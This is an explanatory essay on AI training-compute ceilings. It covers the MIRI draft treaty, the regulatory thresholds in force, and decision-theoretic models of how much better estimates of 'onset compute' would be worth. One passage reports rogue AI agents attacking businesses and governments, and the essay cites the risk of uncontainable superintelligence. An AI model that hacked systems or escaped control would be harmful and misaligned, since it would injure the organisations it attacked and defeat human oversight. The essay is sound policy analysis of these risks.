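# The Value of Better Information About How Much Training Compute Makes AI Dangerous

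## What does a compute ceiling try to stay below?

A compute ceiling is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals for international AI agreements include one to keep developers from building dangerously capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. Nobody knows how much computation such a system takes, but whoever sets the ceiling still has to choose a number. A ceiling that is too high would let developers build dangerous systems, while one that is too low would make the world give up useful technology without making it any safer. Research could reduce the uncertainty, but it takes time and money and its results can be misleading, so another decision is how much a better estimate would be worth.

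### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers while working through a body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (roughly, additions or multiplications of two numbers with decimal points). It is easy to confuse this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers quote in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares compute to the distance a car has traveled. Chip speed would then be the car's speed.

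*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. One NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips a week at full speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Because the totals are so large and so far apart, people in the field compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order above 10^25, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an order. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold (0.7 of an order) a year since 2020.

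### Why proposals limit compute

A compute ceiling is an indirect substitute for a ban on dangerous capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose Technical Governance Team has drafted an example agreement, concedes that banning the capabilities would be ideal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* settles on compute because people learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before a run begins, and an outsider can check the figure because big runs need large numbers of specialized chips.

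Compute can serve this purpose because it is loosely connected with capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data it has not seen. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker, and so less risky, model if its methods stay the same.

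Better data or better algorithms can still make a small run beat a large one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is an example. Earlier GPT models had each been around a hundred times larger than the last, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another step of that size would have required about 10^27 FLOP of initial training, enough to repeat GPT-2's entire training a million times. GPT-5 did not take that step, so forecasts of OpenAI's progress based only on the size of its runs would have been wrong at that point.

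### Onset compute

A compute ceiling is meant to keep training below the amount of compute at which a model first has a specified dangerous capability, given the methods of the time. This amount can be called onset compute.

The compute level a ceiling tries to stay below depends on which capability it is meant to prevent. MIRI's draft agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But MIRI also worries about AI that can do frontier AI research without people, and it notes that AI companies say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help toward biological and chemical weapons. There is no reason to expect these capabilities to appear at the same amount of compute. MIRI judged in 2025 that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the sense it cared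 about. A year later, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that rogue AI agents had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. Both can be true, because AI may already be able to break into a company's computers and still be far from able to destroy humanity. Even for one capability, the danger depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well institutions cope with attacks, as Heim and Koessler point out.

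Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, reduces the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three a year, according to the estimate MIRI uses. Developers also improve models after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 research in which such enhancements had the same effect as training with five to twenty times more compute, although the extra fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the main run's compute. A statement like "danger begins at 10^27 FLOP" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the capability and the date.

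With both of those fixed, onset compute is a single unknown quantity, and a probability distribution can describe what people believe about it. Let X be its base-ten logarithm, so that X = 26 means danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and let F(x) be the probability that X is at or below x. The probability that a ceiling of 10^c FLOP is too high, meaning that it permits a run large enough to be dangerous, is F(c). Raising the ceiling either increases this probability or leaves it unchanged.

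The distribution's width is its standard deviation, measured in orders of magnitude. The safety margin is the distance from the ceiling up to the central estimate. For example, if the central estimate were 10^27 (an invented figure), a ceiling of 10^24 would have a safety margin of three orders of magnitude. The lower tail is the part of the distribution in which danger begins at unexpectedly little compute. The risk at a cautious ceiling depends almost entirely on the lower tail, so two people can agree on the central estimate and still disagree greatly about F(24).

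(This is a simplification. Real capabilities may arrive gradually, and a skilled laboratory will get there with less compute than a clumsy one. The word "first" in the definition handles the second problem by looking to whoever needs the least. The first problem means that somebody has to decide how much capability counts.)

MIRI gives two reasons to doubt that scaling laws could supply the distribution. First, the laws predict loss, which has no meaning of its own. A forecaster must connect loss to a test score and then connect that score to what a model can do in the world, and the last step is notoriously hard. Second, the laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed, but both are improving quickly. MIRI allows that solid predictions might become possible if a halt had actually stopped progress on algorithms and data. The agreement itself could therefore make onset compute easier to estimate.

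### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, draft of November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, get them approved, and submit to monitoring. They could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could change these thresholds later and make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

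A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The draft counts any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them openly, so nobody could take them back. The limit would let people keep using these models but stop them from making large improvements. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 0.02% of the original compute, far less than the 1% that was usual for fine-tuning.

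The ban would apply well below the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. In 2025 a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars, which many start-ups could afford. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, then close to the frontier, had used about four times that much compute. The draft cites older treaties that also set limits below what their parties already had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

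MIRI sets the ceiling so low because, it argues, nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It adds that the models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous capabilities, and that tests of those models are too unreliable to show whether they are. It compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff with almost no idea how far away it is, when "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes."

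One objection to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is that developers have already trained well past it without, on MIRI's own account, reaching the danger point, so there seems to be no reason to go back. The best answer is that the danger point falls to lower amounts of compute as methods improve. MIRI expected its agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then better methods would make a run of 10^24 more capable, "maybe much more capable," than such a run in 2025. A ceiling at the frontier would leave no room for this. Scher and colleagues describe the gap between the ceiling and the frontier as a buffer against algorithmic progress, and the draft restricts research on algorithms as well as training. The fog image supports braking, but it doesn't help choose between a ceiling of 10^24 and one of 10^25, and it assumes that little would be lost by stopping.

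MIRI says that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table," and its stated goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Existing models would stay in use, so the loss would be the benefits of better models that are never trained. MIRI calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. In the notation above, it is betting that F(24) is small, but it gives no figure for F(24).

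Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" at the same 10^24 FLOP as the draft. It came with regulation from 10^21 FLOP and a review at least once a year, because Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time. The two texts count operations at different numerical precisions, so the thresholds differ slightly. More important, methods improved between 2023 and 2025, so the same number of operations produced more capability by the time of the later proposal.

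### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Compute thresholds also exist in law, but they serve a different purpose from a ceiling. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider may still train such a model but, as Heim and Koessler describe the rules, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

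In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's legislature used the same threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A narrower California law passed in 2025, SB 53, also used 10^26, but for disclosure requirements.

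Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, because they regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. The threshold picks out models for closer evaluation, and that evaluation determines what happens next. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them later. A flat ban above 10^24 FLOP goes much further. MIRI would reply that the evaluation comes after training, which is too late if nobody can contain the model. The disagreement depends on whether a model just over the threshold could do irreversible harm before evaluators finished testing it. A model that helps fraudsters surely could not, but the worry is much harder to dismiss for a superintelligence.

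Setting a compute ceiling too low is a worse mistake than setting a reporting threshold too low, because the ceiling stops developers from training the model, while the threshold only adds paperwork. A ceiling also limits what evaluators can learn about large models. Developers can keep training models above a reporting threshold, and evaluators can keep testing them, but if developers obey a ceiling, there are no new models above it to test.

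### How far above 10^24 the largest models are

Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI uses parameter counts and data size, or the number of chips and the length of the run, when it can find those figures. Otherwise, it infers compute from benchmark scores. In a check against models with known compute, the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

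| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 | Epoch AI's confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | high precision |

Epoch's list of these estimates stops in mid-2025. The largest training run on it is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the MIRI ceiling, or 2.7 orders of magnitude above it.

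Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and some later model has probably used more training compute. Epoch AI projected from existing trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Yet none of the ten most recent items in its *Data Insights*, which run from mid-September to 18 November 2026, reports a new record. Two discussions on the forum LessWrong suggest higher figures, but these are informal guesses, not a developer's figures or an institute's estimates. *model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5," from the developer Anthropic. *my picture of the present in ai* treats Mythos as plausibly among the first models big enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. If the first guess is right, the gap to the MIRI ceiling is 3.1 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7, which barely affects the argument about where the ceiling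 should be.

The secrecy does make onset compute harder to estimate. If evaluators find a dangerous capability in a model, they learn that the onset, with current methods, is no higher than that model's training compute. But if outsiders know that compute only to within a factor of two or more, their upper bound on the onset is just as uncertain.

The hardware for runs of this size already exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Based on the table's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half.

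### No ceiling in force

As of December 2026, there is no sign that any international ceiling on training compute is in force. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States, which has the most prominent AI developers, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The United States and China have agreed on narrower measures. Their leaders' earlier meetings that year produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The US Treasury secretary told reporters that in Shenzhen the leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should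 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Several governments and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have backed a French-led declaration on AI safety. They promise to share more information and give early warning of serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as voluntary and non-binding, and BetaKit reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed it.

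In October 2026, a group of researchers argued in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* for a worldwide pause enforced through chip factories. The factories would stop making chips suitable for training and make only chips that run approved models. Even under that plan, somebody would have to decide when training may resume and at what scale, which requires some view of the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

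Several kinds of research could inform that view. Capability evaluations test what a trained model can do, usually on tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Interpretability research tries to understand a model's internal computations rather than only its outputs. Measurements of algorithmic progress track how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Each costs money and leaves some of the uncertainty in place. Suppose an agreement like MIRI's existed, and its drafters had set the ceiling low because they did not know how much training compute makes AI dangerous. How much would it be worth to know more, which of these kinds of evidence would change the estimate most, and would a narrower estimate be reason enough to raise the ceiling?

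## How is the value of better information calculated?

Better information about onset compute helps whoever sets a ceiling only if it might lead them to set a better one. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after seeing the evidence rather than before. By the 1960s, statisticians and engineers had worked out how to calculate it for business problems, such as whether to accept a batch of parts from a supplier. The calculation needs a list of possible actions, a probability for each possible state of the world, and a score for each action in each state. There are no agreed figures of this kind for compute ceilings, so the ceiling figures below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

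### A choice between two ceilings

Suppose an agency must choose between a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a ceiling of 10^27. It thinks there is a 90% chance that danger begins at 10^28 FLOP, which would make both ceilings safe, and a 10% chance that danger begins at 10^25, which would make only the low one safe. The high ceiling allows 1,000 times more training compute, which brings benefits worth 3 units. If a developer crosses the danger point, the loss is 100 units. The low ceiling has an expected value of 0 and the high ceiling has an expected value of 3 − (10% × 100) = −7, so the agency chooses the low one.

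Now suppose the agency could find out exactly where danger begins before it chose. There is a 90% chance that it would learn the high ceiling was safe, adopt it, and gain 3. Otherwise it would keep the low ceiling and gain nothing. Its average gain would be 2.7, and its best choice without the information was worth 0, so the information is worth 2.7. All of that value comes from the chance of learning that the high ceiling is safe, because the agency would have kept the low ceiling without the information.

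Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the high ceiling is safe. It will report that the high ceiling is safe 82% of the time, and after such a report the chance that danger begins at 10^25 falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The high ceiling is then worth about 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, so the agency adopts it. The study is worth 82% of 1.8, or about 1.5.

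If a study is right only 70% of the time, a reassuring report from it would reduce the chance of early danger from 10% to 4.5%. The high ceiling is worth adopting only if that chance is below 3%, so the agency would keep the low ceiling whatever the study found. The study is therefore worth nothing to the agency, even though a reassuring report would more than halve its estimate of the danger. In this example, the same is true of any study with a reliability below about 78%.

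The same reasoning applies to tests of AI systems. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) uses a formal model of a firm that evaluates its own AI agent to show that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on its results. The firm's evaluations produced findings every fortnight, but engineers changed the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, although bundling many changes into a few releases would have left the same record.

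### Perfect information, single components and imperfect studies

The standard definitions come from two Harvard professors, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Write u(a, θ) for the value of taking action a when the true state of the world is θ, and E for an average weighted by probability. Somebody who must act now can do no better than the action with the highest average value, max E[u(a, θ)]. Somebody who will learn θ first can pick the best action for each state. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

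Value of perfect information = E[max u(a, θ)] − max E[u(a, θ)]

The two terms differ only in whether the decision-maker chooses before or after the uncertainty is resolved. In the example above, the term is 2.7 for choosing after and 0 for choosing before.

An imperfect study produces some result z, after which θ is still uncertain but the probabilities have changed. Its value is:

Value of a study = E[max E[u(a, θ) | z]] − max E[u(a, θ)]

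To calculate this before the study is run, one finds the best action after each possible result, then averages the expected values of those actions, weighted by how likely each result looks today. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this preposterior analysis. Subtracting the study's cost gives its net gain. No study can do better than perfect information, so the first formula sets an upper limit on what any study is worth. The first formula is often much easier to calculate than the second, so it can quickly rule out an expensive study without anyone having to model it.

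Often several things are uncertain, and a study can resolve only one. "Information Value Theory," a 1966 paper by the engineer Ronald Howard, analyzes this case (reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). In its example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the work will cost or what its lowest rival will bid. Any cost from 0 to 1 is equally likely, as is any rival bid from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

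Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal one of the unknowns for a fee. Knowing its own cost would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can do more with it. It can bid just below the rival and win whenever the contract looks worth having, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid bad contracts and adjust its bid a little. How uncertain people are about something is therefore a poor guide to how much they should pay to study it.

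Knowing both figures would add 29/96, slightly more than 28/96, the sum of the two separate values. With both, the company could win every profitable contract and no others. If it knew only its own cost, it would sometimes bid too high and miss a profitable contract, and if it knew only the rival's bid, it could win a contract that cost more to carry out than it paid. Valuing studies one at a time and adding up the results can therefore be a mistake.

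### Why free information cannot hurt

A person who is free to ignore a study can't expect to lose by seeing its result, as long as the study costs nothing. Some action, A, looks best today. After any result, the person can still choose A, so the best action at that point is at least as good as A. The expected value of A, averaged over all possible results, is the same as it is today. The average value of the best action therefore can't be lower than today's value of A, and it is higher if any possible result would make another action better.

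Philosophers usually credit this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but others had it earlier. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved it in a note left unpublished at his death in 1930. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, and a blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false without them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the main ones. The decision-maker's actions must not affect how likely the different states are. Her later choices must follow the plans she would make now, and her probabilities must obey the usual mathematical rules. The economist Jack Hirshleifer also showed in 1971 that other people's responses to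 information can leave everyone worse off. This could easily happen with a compute ceiling. A published estimate of where danger begins would help a regulator keep training below that point, but a reckless developer could also learn from it roughly how much compute to get.

The value of information also depends on whether the decision-maker is free to ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for a cautious decision-maker who must act on whatever signal arrives. The two-ceiling example shows that information can also have negative value with ordinary probabilities. If the agency had to raise the ceiling whenever the 70% study reported that it was safe, it would do so 66% of the time and gain 3 each time, but in 3% of all cases it would suffer the loss of 100. On average it would lose about 1, so it would be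 better off without the study.

### A model of the ceiling

Onset compute could take any value, so a more realistic model replaces the two possible danger points with a continuous distribution. Suppose X, the base-ten logarithm of onset compute, has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The central estimate is then that danger begins at 10^29 FLOP, with about a two-thirds chance that it begins between 10^27.5 and 10^30.5 FLOP.

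Let the ceiling be 10^c FLOP. Each order of magnitude that it permits is worth 1 unit, and crossing X costs L units, with L = 100. Assume also that somebody will always train right up to the ceiling, so the loss is certain to happen if the ceiling is above X. F(c) is the probability of that, and the net value of a ceiling is:

V(c) = c − L × F(c)

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chance that it is too high | Expected loss | Net value |
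|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.04% | 0.04 | 23.96 |
| 10^25 | 0.38% | 0.38 | 24.62 |
| 10^25.16 | 0.52% | 0.52 | 24.64 |
| 10^26 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 23.7 |
| 10^27 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| 10^28 | 25% | 25 | 2.8 |

To find the best ceiling exactly, consider raising it by a tiny step, d. The benefit is d. The chance that danger begins within that step is f(c) × d, where f is the probability density of X (the height of the bell curve at that point). The expected loss therefore rises by L × f(c) × d. The step is worth taking as long as L × f(c) is less than 1, so the ceiling should stop where:

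L × f(c) = 1

The height of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is known at every point, so one can solve this for the safety margin between the central estimate and the ceiling:

μ − c = σ × √(2 ln(L / (σ√(2π))))

With σ = 1.5 and L = 100, the fraction inside the logarithm is 26.6 and the square root is 2.56. The margin is 1.5 × 2.56 = 3.84 orders of magnitude, which puts the ceiling at 10^25.16, or about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This ceiling has a 0.5% chance of being too high.

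(The equation also has a solution above the mean, at 32.84, but that is the worst ceiling in the neighborhood. And since the benefits in this formula keep growing while the loss stays at 100, it would eventually recommend going straight through the danger point to a ceiling of around 10^125 FLOP. Nobody will ever train a model that large, so the flaw does no harm here.)

This ceiling is about 7,000 times lower than the amount of compute at which danger most likely begins. It has to be that low because setting the ceiling too high loses much more than setting it too low. A ceiling of 10^24 loses about 0.7 units compared with the best ceiling, while a ceiling of 10^27 loses almost 7, even though it would usually turn out to be safe.

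An agency that knew X exactly would set the ceiling just below it, for an average net value of 29. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is 24.64. The value of perfect information is the difference, about 4.4 units. Of this, 3.84 comes from compute that the cautious ceiling forbids but would usually have been safe, and the other 0.52 is the expected loss from accidentally crossing the danger point.

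So in this model, almost nine-tenths of the benefit of knowing X comes from being able to train larger models. Only a little comes from preventing disasters, because the model starts with the best available ceiling, which already prevents nearly all of them. Developers today train with no ceiling, so information that led governments to adopt one could prevent far more disasters.

### The value of an imperfect study

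Suppose a study would reduce the standard deviation of X from 1.5 to 1.0. Before the study runs, we can calculate how far the central estimate is likely to move, even though we can't know where it will end up. The variance of the new central estimate equals the variance that the study removes, which is 1.5² − 1.0² = 1.25. The new central estimate therefore has a normal distribution around 29 with a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12.

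With a standard deviation of 1.0, the safety margin shrinks from 3.84 to 2.72. The average ceiling after the study is 29 − 2.72 = 26.28, about 1.1 higher than before. The chance of crossing also falls slightly, to 0.33%. The average net value is therefore 26.28 − 0.33 = 25.95, and the study is worth about 1.3 units. These are averages over the study's possible findings. In about 16% of cases, the study would lead the agency to lower the ceiling.

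A fairly crude study could reduce the standard deviation to the 1.0 assumed above. Suppose the error in its estimate of X has a standard deviation of 1.34 orders of magnitude, so that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 20. Combining this estimate with the original distribution gives a standard deviation of 1.0. If the study's estimate were 31, for example, the agency would move its central estimate from 29 to 30.1 and its ceiling to 27.4.

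The study removes 56% of the variance but captures only 30% of the value of perfect information. Smaller studies do even worse. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) explains this with the example of a woman deciding how much insurance to buy, who learns that her risk is slightly higher or lower than she thought. If she wouldn't buy insurance either way, the news is worth nothing. If it leads her to change her level of cover a little, it's worth only a little, because the level she would otherwise have chosen was almost right. In that case, the value grows with the square of the change in her estimated risk.

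The same is true of the ceiling model. A study that typically moves the central estimate by a tenth of an order of magnitude is worth less than 0.01 units, while one that typically moves it by a full order of magnitude is worth about 1 unit, more than a hundred times as much. One good study is probably a better choice than ten slight ones that share the same flaws.

One can also use the model to value a single component of the uncertainty, as Howard did with the bids. Suppose X is the sum of two independent unknowns, one with a standard deviation of 1.12 and the other with 1.0. The first might be how much compute a dangerous capability takes with some reference set of methods, and the second how far today's methods have moved that figure. Learning only the first exactly is worth 1.3 units, and learning only the second is worth 1.0. Learning both is worth 4.4, nearly twice the two separate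 values combined, because the agency must keep a wide margin while either is unknown and can drop the margin once it knows both.

### How large is the loss?

The loss L is the least certain number in the model. With the same distribution for X, the results depend on it as follows:

| Loss from crossing (L) | Best ceiling (FLOP) | Chance that it is too high | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
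| 100 | 10^25.16 | 0.5% | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 10^23.99 | 0.04% | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 10^23.04 | 0.004% | 6.3 |
| 80,000 | 10^22.30 | 0.0004% | 7.0 |

Making the loss ten times larger lowers the ceiling by only about one order of magnitude, because the bell curve falls so steeply in its lower tail that a modestly lower ceiling makes danger much less likely. This steepness is an assumption. At 10^22.3 FLOP, the ceiling is about four and a half standard deviations below the mean, and nobody has evidence about the shape of the distribution that far from the mean.

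With a loss of 1,000, the best ceiling is almost exactly the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI and Miotti proposed. The match comes entirely from the inputs, so it doesn't support their figure. A central estimate of 10^31 instead of 10^29 would have put the ceiling at 10^26. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) classed 10^26 as above the frontier at the time. It classed 10^24 as below the frontier and called a threshold there the most cautious approach.

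How bad a loss of 100 is depends on what one more order of magnitude of compute is worth. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that it is worth $1 trillion. A loss of 100 is then $100 trillion. American government agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they assess safety rules, according to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. At $10 million per life, $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths. The death of all eight billion people would correspond to a loss of 80,000, which is the last row of the table. Anyone who thinks that crossing the danger point means human extinction should find L = 100 far too low, unless they also think that the benefits of more compute are enormous.

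Many people will object to putting a price on such a loss. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that a common unit could usually be found, and that it needn't be money. For example, a clinic director choosing between two drugs could count patients cured, and could allow for the new drug's side effects by asking how many more cures would make up for them. It's harder to say how many orders of magnitude of training compute would make up for a global catastrophe, especially when the people who benefit may not be the ones who die.

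Howard took a stricter view in a 1980 essay. He argued that a person can sensibly put a money value on small risks to her own life, but that only she, or an agent she has chosen, may ethically use that value. For risks that some people impose on others, he proposed a legal limit based on society's experience. Anyone who wanted to exceed it would have to show they had enough insurance to pay the damages. No insurer could cover the end of civilization, so under Howard's approach a limit on the risk would be the natural basis for a ceiling.

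A limit of this kind is easy to add to the model. If the chance of crossing must not exceed 0.1%, the ceiling is 10^24.36 FLOP. An agency that put the loss at about 445 would choose the same ceiling, so the limit implies a loss of that size. The implied loss depends on the standard deviation, and would be about 297 if the standard deviation were 1.0. Someone who keeps to a fixed limit therefore treats the same catastrophe as less serious when they know more about where it begins. That seems odd, though a defender of the limit could answer that it protects people's rights and was never meant to measure the loss.

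Experts who are willing to put a number on the loss, L, can still disagree about its size. Suppose half of them put L at 100 and half at 1,000, and the agency thinks each half is equally likely to be right. To maximize expected value, it should use the average, 550, which gives a ceiling of 10^24.26. This is closer to the cautious experts' choice than to the midpoint between the two camps, because underestimating the loss is again the worse mistake. An agency that uses 100 when the truth is 1,000 gives up 3.6 units, while one that makes the opposite mistake gives up only 0.7. Finding out which half was right would be worth about 0.3 units, much less than the 1.3 from the study of X. So in this example, research on onset compute is a better investment than settling the dispute about the loss.

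But this calculation puts odds on each side of the disagreement, and some people refuse to do that. They might say only that L is between 100 and 1,000 and choose the ceiling with the best worst-case result. They would then act as if L were 1,000 and set the ceiling at about 10^24. The guarantee that free information can't hurt is weaker for people who reason this way. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's result doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* is more reassuring about the case that matters most here, which is deciding what research to fund. A funder can always choose not to act on inconclusive evidence, so the value of a study to them can't be negative, even under a worst-case rule.

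### What the model leaves out

The benefits of more compute probably don't grow by the same amount with every order of magnitude. In that case, the rule for the best ceiling becomes L × f(c) = b(c), where b(c) is the value of the next order of magnitude above c. Only the ratio of the loss to this benefit matters, so a loss of 100 with a benefit of 0.1 gives the same ceiling as a loss of 1,000 with a benefit of 1.

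The value of information also depends on the benefits of compute well above the best ceiling. If compute beyond 10^27 FLOP brought no extra benefit, the best ceiling would still be 10^25.16, because the benefits near that level would be unchanged. But an agency that learned X exactly would gain much less from finding that X is high, so the value of perfect information would fall from 4.4 to 2.3. Two people could therefore agree on today's ceiling and still disagree by a factor of two about how much to spend on research.

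The model also assumes that there is a single danger point and that limiting compute is a good way to stay below it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a lack of scientific consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers favor them if they are well designed, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. If compute is a poor proxy, two developers using the same amount could be at very different distances from danger, and the distribution of X would have to be wider.

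The model also leaves out change over time. If methods become about three times more efficient each year, as MIRI estimates, X would fall by almost half an order of magnitude annually, and the ceiling would have to fall at the same rate to keep the risk constant. The danger point would also have moved by the time a two-year study was finished. Nor does the model include what people learn when a larger run turns out to be harmless.

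As of December 2026, there appears to be no published calculation of the value of information for a compute ceiling. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes close. It derives thresholds for dangerous capabilities from expected harm, which is also the basis of the ceiling model, but its thresholds apply to what an AI can do, not to how much compute was used to train it. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but finds the data on biological weapons too thin to set one. It identifies expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack as a key missing input.

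Jones's "AI Dilemma" model is closer to the choice of a ceiling. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary for non-economists, describes a simplified version in which people decide how long to leave AI switched on. The longer it stays on, the more they can consume and the less likely they are to survive. This decision has the same form as setting a ceiling, except that the benefits grow exponentially. In the summary, the value of the future is 20 or 100 times the initial level of welfare, depending on the discount rate. If a catastrophe would destroy that whole future, while the benefits of more compute came only in the near term, a fivefold difference like this could raise L from 100 to 500 and lower the ceiling by about 0.85 orders of magnitude.

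In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones asks how much society should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP on limiting deaths from Covid-19, and an earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that people would have paid 28% to avoid the pandemic, assuming that it killed 0.44% of them. By the same reasoning, a person who values her life at $10 million would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying that even a 1% risk would justify "economically large and meaningful" measures. His calculation gives the value of reducing the risk, which is separate from the value of estimating it better. Calculating the value of a better estimate for a compute ceiling would require a distribution for onset compute that people were willing to defend.

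## When does a narrower estimate justify a higher ceiling?

A narrower estimate of onset compute justifies a higher ceiling if it lowers the estimated probability of danger at compute levels near the present ceiling. Most good studies would do this on average, because a narrower distribution usually has a thinner lower tail. But a study can also narrow the distribution while moving it downward, or by cutting off only its upper end. The estimate can also narrow because experts have become more confident without learning anything. A ceiling that rose automatically whenever the estimate narrowed would therefore sometimes rise when it should fall.

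### A margin that depends on the width

A limit on risk is the simplest way to connect the width of the estimate to the ceiling. Suppose an agency will accept at most a 5% chance that its ceiling is too high. If X, the base-ten logarithm of onset compute, has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then 5% of the distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The highest acceptable ceiling is therefore 10^c FLOP, where:

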